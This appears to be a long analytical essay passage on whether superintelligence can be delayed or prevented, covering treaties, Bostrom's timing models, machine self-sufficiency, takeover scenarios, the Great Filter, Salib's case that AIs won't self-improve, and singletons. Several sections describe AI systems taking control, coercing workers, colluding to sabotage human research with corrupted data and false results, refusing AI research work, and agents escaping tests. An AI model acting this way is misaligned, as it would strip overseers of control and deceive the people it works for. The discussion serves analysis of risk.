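Whether countries would want a ban depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Carlsmith imagines two countries, each of which can rush or hold back. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the world that follows is somewhere between the one you would have made and the one your rival would have made. You have good reason to rush if your rival is rushing,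 but if your rival is holding back, your choice depends on how much you would dislike your rival's world.

If extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country 1 and a world led by your rival *v*, a shared world halfway between the last two is worth (1 + *v*)/2. When your rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Restraint is better if *v* is above about 0.11, so you would rush only if you thought a world led by your rival was barely better than extinction. If you think all three risks are a tenth as large, rushing is worth 0.95 and restraint is better only if *v* is above about 0.92, a value few governments would give a world led by their main rival. On Carlsmith's figures, the two countries could keep a treaty largely out of self-interest. A leader who thinks the danger is small and the prize is large, as Trump's speech suggests he does, would want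 to break it.

### How long a stop could last

Carlsmith wants governments to be able to halt AI development if the evidence shows they need to, which he calls "building the brakes", but he does not want to halt it indefinitely. A country that is ahead could also slow down alone, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national rules, which governments can already enforce, than about international ones. He also worries that a badly designed ban might concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Still, he thinks even a limited stop is worthwhile if it gives safety researchers more time.

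The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how long people alive today would want to wait for superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will eventually die without it, but it might keep them alive far longer. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake. The strategy that comes out best under many of his assumptions is "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026), in which developers move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

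A much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows why the best pause might be short. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give everyone still alive an enormously longer life. If safety research halves the danger every two years, the best wait for people alive today is about six and a half years. After that, another year of waiting would be expected to lose more lives than it saves. If halving the danger takes 50 years, it is best for them not to wait at all.

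Future generations would want a much longer wait, since a few decades matter little to them compared with extinction. Bostrom left out their interests. The version he posted for discussion, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that other important factors would affect the best date. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic expected people to use the surgery comparison as a vague argument for speeding up anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

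Whether or not Bostrom's reasoning is good advice, it describes a motive that a long ban would have to overcome. A healthy forty-year-old loses little by waiting five years, but a fifty-year ban would probably outlast them. Old or sick people have the most to lose from any wait, and some of them run governments or could pay for a secret laboratory. They might fully understand the danger and still think the risk is worth taking.

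Some people have the opposite worry, that a temporary stop would never end. If developers have to prove that a system is safe, and nobody can prove that a very capable system is not hiding its intentions, regulators could keep refusing permission for decades. Like other regulators, they would also risk less blame by refusing than by approving. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could veto any relaxation of the rules.

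But a ban could stay in force and still stop working. To prevent superintelligence, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, finding the chips and watching the researchers in every country capable of building it, while the forbidden work became cheaper. The veto that prevents them from relaxing the treaty could also prevent them from tightening it. In an emergency, the technical staff could lower the cap immediately, but only for 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it there. Without agreement, the cap would stay at 10²⁴ operations while the models it allowed kept improving.

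A temporary ban therefore seems more likely to weaken over time than to become permanent by accident. It might last indefinitely if governments stopped AI research and chip-making so completely that people lost the necessary skills, but neither proposal goes that far. If a ban collapsed after many years, developers might suddenly be able to combine large numbers of chips with all the methods discovered in the meantime. Carlsmith worries about this kind of "overhang" because AI could then improve faster than society could adapt to it.

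## What happens if dangerous AI comes first

Companies and governments could lose the chance to restrain AI even before anyone builds a superintelligence. A weaker system might cause a disaster that wrecks industry, or take control away from people. It might also refuse to build anything stronger than itself. Whether superintelligence would still follow depends less on how much harm people suffer than on what the machines could and would do afterwards.

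### Who keeps the machines running

AI could help cause a nuclear war or an engineered plague that kills most people. Chalmers counted such disasters among his "defeaters", the things that could prevent a singularity. How long the disaster would hold back superintelligence depends on whether machines could by then run power stations, make chips and repair themselves without human help.

AI Impacts points out that AI systems run on electricity from power plants that people operate, so a system that killed everyone now would probably doom itself. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 also depended on those plants.

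Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and data centres, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up new buildings to hold them. If people still did the physical work at power plants when they died, even very capable AI systems might not get enough robots working before the electricity failed.

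| | Machines can maintain themselves | Machines cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Many people survive | Development may continue, with or without people | Development stops until people recover |
| Nobody survives | Development may continue without people | Permanent stop |

In the last case, the stop is permanent only if no other intelligent species evolves on Earth. An AI system that planned ahead would have good reason to avoid human extinction before machines were self-sufficient, since it would stop running too. Extinction at that stage would therefore most likely come from an accident, or from people using AI as a weapon. An AI system that killed everyone deliberately would probably wait until machines could keep going without people.

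If a disaster killed nine people in ten, about 800 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. There would be enough survivors, but they would be scattered, and many would have the wrong skills. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the technicians knew was never written down.

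After a real disaster, superintelligence would probably take longer to arrive, since the survivors would have to grow food and restore order first. They would still have books, ruined machines to copy and perhaps some working AI models to advise them. Superintelligence might come decades or centuries late, or never if every later generation remembered what AI had done and chose not to build it again.

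### When machines might manage alone

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist by early 2036. Lee thinks the chance of one within twenty years is below 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks they mainly need better brains, which AI progress should supply. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands, and wear out too quickly. He became cautious after watching small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. They worked well, but their maker has grown much more slowly than he expected.

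Doubling robot production every year would not make machines independent of people unless the robots also lasted or could repair one another. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and over 100 million after fourteen. But if each robot broke down for good after a week, an output of 10 million a year would keep only about 190,000 working at any time.

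AI systems might avoid the problem by inventing something quite different, such as tiny machines that copy themselves like bacteria. Cotra finds this hard to rule out, and Lee suspects it would take decades. Such an invention would need science far beyond today's, so the systems that made it might already be close to superintelligence.

Self-sufficient machines would not necessarily be superintelligent. Cotra expects them to go on to train much more capable systems, but does not include this in the definition of self-sufficiency. If a population of machines could only copy and repair itself, superintelligence would remain possible, but those machines would not develop it.

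### Takeover without extinction

A misaligned system could take power long before it stopped needing people. Cotra thinks AI systems might control the world securely while still depending on humans for important physical work. Lee can imagine an AI that makes all the major decisions for a society and directs workers through cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace the workers, although he hopes people would refuse to cooperate.

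Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of workers, spread across mines, forests and telephone lines all over the world. That many people could strike or rebel. Cotra is more worried about a time when a few thousand workers would be enough, because a system might then be able to rely on people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly.

A takeover would end human control and remove the governments that might have restrained research, but it would leave the data centres, chip factories and trained models in working order. The usual reason to expect self-improvement to continue is that being smarter probably helps you achieve whatever you want. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the danger of superintelligence, makes this argument. If this is right, a takeover would bring superintelligence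 sooner, though the superintelligence would not serve human aims.

### What a silent sky can show

Nobody has seen an AI takeover on Earth, so some writers look for evidence in space. Astronomers have found no sign of any other civilisation. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that this needs an explanation, because a civilisation able to travel between stars should eventually spread and visibly change the stars it reaches. Many steps separate dead matter from a civilisation that spreads through space, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, animals that use tools and space travel. At least one of these steps must be extremely improbable. Hanson called whatever makes the path so hard the Great Filter, and asked whether humans had already passed most of it.

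The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that AI could be the filter. He expects superintelligence to arrive well before people can live independently on several planets, and thinks other civilisations would face the same mismatch. They would then last only 100 to 200 years after they became able to communicate by radio. He estimates the number *N* of such civilisations in our galaxy from their lifetime *L* in years:

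*N* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × *L*

One factor of 0.1 covers the formation of stars and suitable planets. The other is an optimistic guess at how often life, intelligence and technology follow. If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, the galaxy would have only one or two at a time, and our telescopes would probably miss them.

The silence fits this estimate, but it fits very different ones just as well, so we can't use it to determine whether civilisations are short-lived or rarely arise. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer a far smaller figure for life and intelligence. If that figure were 0.0001, civilisations could last 100,000 years and there would still be only about one in the galaxy.

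The standard objection to AI as the Great Filter is that the AI would outlive its makers. Hanson wrote in a parenthesis that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) develops this argument. An AI that destroyed its civilisation and then spread through space would itself be the kind of expanding life that astronomers have not seen. So the more likely it is that most of the filter lies ahead of us, the less likely it is that AI of this kind usually ends civilisations like ours.

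Garrett's paper partly supports this objection. He finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its biological makers, and says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel. But he also describes a war in which AI weapons destroy both people and machines. The objection does not apply to that war, because nothing survives to spread. AI can therefore be the filter only if it usually destroys itself too, or if the AIs that survive remain undetected.

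It would also have to do so almost every time. Suppose some number of civilisations reached our stage early enough for us to see what became of them, and each had the same independent chance of producing an AI that spread visibly. The table shows the highest that chance could be while still leaving at least a 5 per cent chance that we would see nothing.

| Earlier civilisations at our stage | Largest chance that each produced a visible, spreading AI |
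|---|---|
| None | Any |
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| 1 million | 0.0003 per cent |

If there were a million earlier civilisations, the silence would be very strong evidence against AI that spreads through space, but if there were none, it would be no evidence about AI at all. Nobody knows how many there were, and life's history on Earth doesn't settle the question.

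Hanson explains why with five combination locks that someone must open by trial and error within an hour. The three hardest would take one, ten and a hundred hours on average, but in the rare cases where the person opens all five in time, each of those three takes about a quarter of an hour or less. Similarly, we could exist only on a planet where every step had succeeded, so we can learn little about how hard each step was from the time it took on Earth.

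### Reasons the sky might look empty anyway

The objection also assumes that we would notice an AI civilisation, but *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) argues that we might not. Our instruments can detect only some kinds of technology, and a civilisation that advances quickly soon moves beyond those kinds. If its technology doubles in power at a steady rate, and we can recognise it over a millionfold range of power, it stays detectable for about twenty doublings. That is around 100 years if each doubling takes five years, but less than 20 if each takes well under a year.

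This explains the absence of radio signals better than the absence of large-scale engineering. A civilisation that enclosed stars to collect their energy would give off waste heat however advanced it was, and Garrett recommends looking for it. He also accepts that old beacons might keep transmitting for thousands of years after their makers had moved on. In his 2024 paper he suggested that the silence meant civilisations die out early, but in his 2026 paper he suggested that they may live on where we can't detect them.

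They might also spread quietly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once a civilisation has AI and automated industry, it is hard to explain why it would not at least send out quiet probes or archives. The paper argues that a rational AI could have reasons to expand even without human vanity, because what is rational depends on a system's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or study rare life, for example, would have reasons to travel. But a few silent probes would be very hard to find.

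Even a conspicuous civilisation could go unseen for most of its approach if it expanded fast enough. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes Hanson's later view that by the time we noticed such a civilisation, it would be nearly too late. If one set out from a million light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, its light would reach us only about 10,000 years before it did, so we would see no sign of it for the first 99 per cent of its journey.

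*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) draws a much firmer conclusion from the silence, suggesting that machines never become conscious because if they did, we would see them colonising the universe. But a machine doesn't need to be conscious to mine asteroids and copy itself, and a superintelligence doesn't need to leave its planet. The silence is evidence that the universe doesn't contain many civilisations like ours whose AI usually spreads where we can see it. It doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, or that a misaligned system on Earth would stop short of it.

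### Why an AI might refuse to build its successor

An AI that had taken power, or was about to, might not want a stronger one to exist. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have the same reasons to fear superintelligence as humans do. When he writes that an AI has fears or wants, he means only that a system pursuing goals would act as if it had them.

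Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable one. If the new machine has a different goal, such as collecting steel, it may take its maker apart for the metal. Giving it the same goal may not help. If each machine gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the first has to compete with a more capable machine for the same wire.

Both machines could share one measure of success that counts every paper clip, whichever machine makes it. Salib thinks this would still fail, because training does not reliably produce a system that pursues what it was rewarded for. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which it could do only with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect every key it found. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

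In the same way, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, and its successor might value casting it. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goals among the billions of numbers in its network and transfer them accurately. People don't know how to do that, and Salib sees no reason it should be much easier for an AI of roughly human ability.

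The AI's next step depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and making a successor share its goals, which researchers call alignment. An AI will pause if it recognises the danger before it can solve alignment, but has no need to if it solves alignment first. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three, since most people can follow the argument, while only a few can improve on the best AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

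### Ways past the refusal

An AI might improve itself with little risk to its goals by running on faster chips, learning more about the world or building narrow tools for particular jobs, and it could keep a backup in case a change went wrong. Salib replies that copies may become competitors and that a mind running at enormous speed may develop new priorities. Both are possible, but they give an AI less reason to stop than the prospect of a successor with unknown goals. He accepts that better hardware would be a fairly safe improvement, but says it would be limited and that people might notice if it required a new chip factory. A long series of small, safe steps could take a system well past the human level.

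The AI might also solve alignment and then go on to superintelligence with its own goals intact. This would end the pause without making people safer, because those goals might differ from ours. Salib hopes people would solve the problem first. If alignment is much harder than everything else, he thinks the pause could be very long or even indefinite, but it would still depend on alignment remaining unsolved.

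Salib's argument requires an AI with lasting goals to protect, and many useful systems may have none. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could already explain why a more powerful AI might threaten a weaker one. More capable models now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, so being able to explain the danger has evidently not been enough to stop them. Salib could answer that these models are following instructions rather than protecting goals of their own, and he excludes systems that lack a basic model of their goals. But people can use obedient systems to reach superintelligence just as well.

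Developers also choose which models stay in use. A company would probably retrain or withdraw a model that refused to help with AI research, and keep one that cooperated. Even if most systems at a certain level of ability tended to refuse, the ones in use might be the exceptions.

An AI that wants to protect its goals may still build a stronger successor that probably won't share them, if it expects a rival to build one otherwise. Suppose the AI values its present position at 1, and a stronger successor at 2 if the successor shares its goals and 0 if not. If it thinks the chance of sharing is 30 per cent, building a successor is worth 0.6 and refusing is worth 1, so it should refuse. But suppose someone else may build a stronger system with different goals unless the AI acts first. If the AI puts the chance of that above 40 per cent, refusing is worth less than 0.6, and it should build.

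An AI that belongs to a company is in a particularly weak position, because the company will probably replace it within months whatever it does. Salib thinks AI systems might overcome such pressure by cooperating. Only a few may be able to improve themselves, and they might be able to read one another's code to check that none of them was cheating. They could also sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results.

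Sabotage might delay superintelligence, but it would have to succeed undetected in every laboratory. The AI systems would also have to keep their agreement as people built new systems that had never joined it. A refusal to build superintelligence is much more likely to last if the refusing AI already controls everyone else who could build it.

### A single power that forbids it

A singleton might be able to prevent superintelligence from being built. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the main features of its territory. A world republic, a global dictatorship or a powerful AI could each be a singleton. So could a moral code, if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else.

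A singleton would remove the competition on which Vinge's argument depends. Hanson gives a historical example of competition defeating restraint. Imperial China turned away from exploration for a time, but European countries did not, and they eventually filled the gap. A singleton would have no rivals to pursue what it chose to give up. Bostrom writes that a power with a large enough technological lead could stop others from catching up, and that it might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

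If an AI somewhat more capable than humans ruled the world and feared a stronger successor, it would have the motive and the means to stop AI development permanently. It could close chip factories, monitor researchers and forbid its own copies to experiment. Unlike supporters of a human ban, it would not have to persuade a parliament or a rival government.

But a singleton could also use its power to build superintelligence. With no rivals, it could take as long as it liked to solve alignment and then build it safely. It might want superintelligence to cure disease, survive the death of the sun or prepare to meet another civilisation. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he did not say that the singleton would forbid further progress.

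A singleton that banned superintelligence would also have to remain powerful and unwilling to build it forever. A human dictatorship could change its mind when a new leader took over, and an AI might do so after a discovery that made building a successor seem safe. The surveillance needed to enforce the ban might require better AI, and each improvement would bring the ruler closer to what it had forbidden. Distance could also weaken its control. Bostrom notes that a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. The singleton would therefore have to prevent such colonies or keep them under its control forever.
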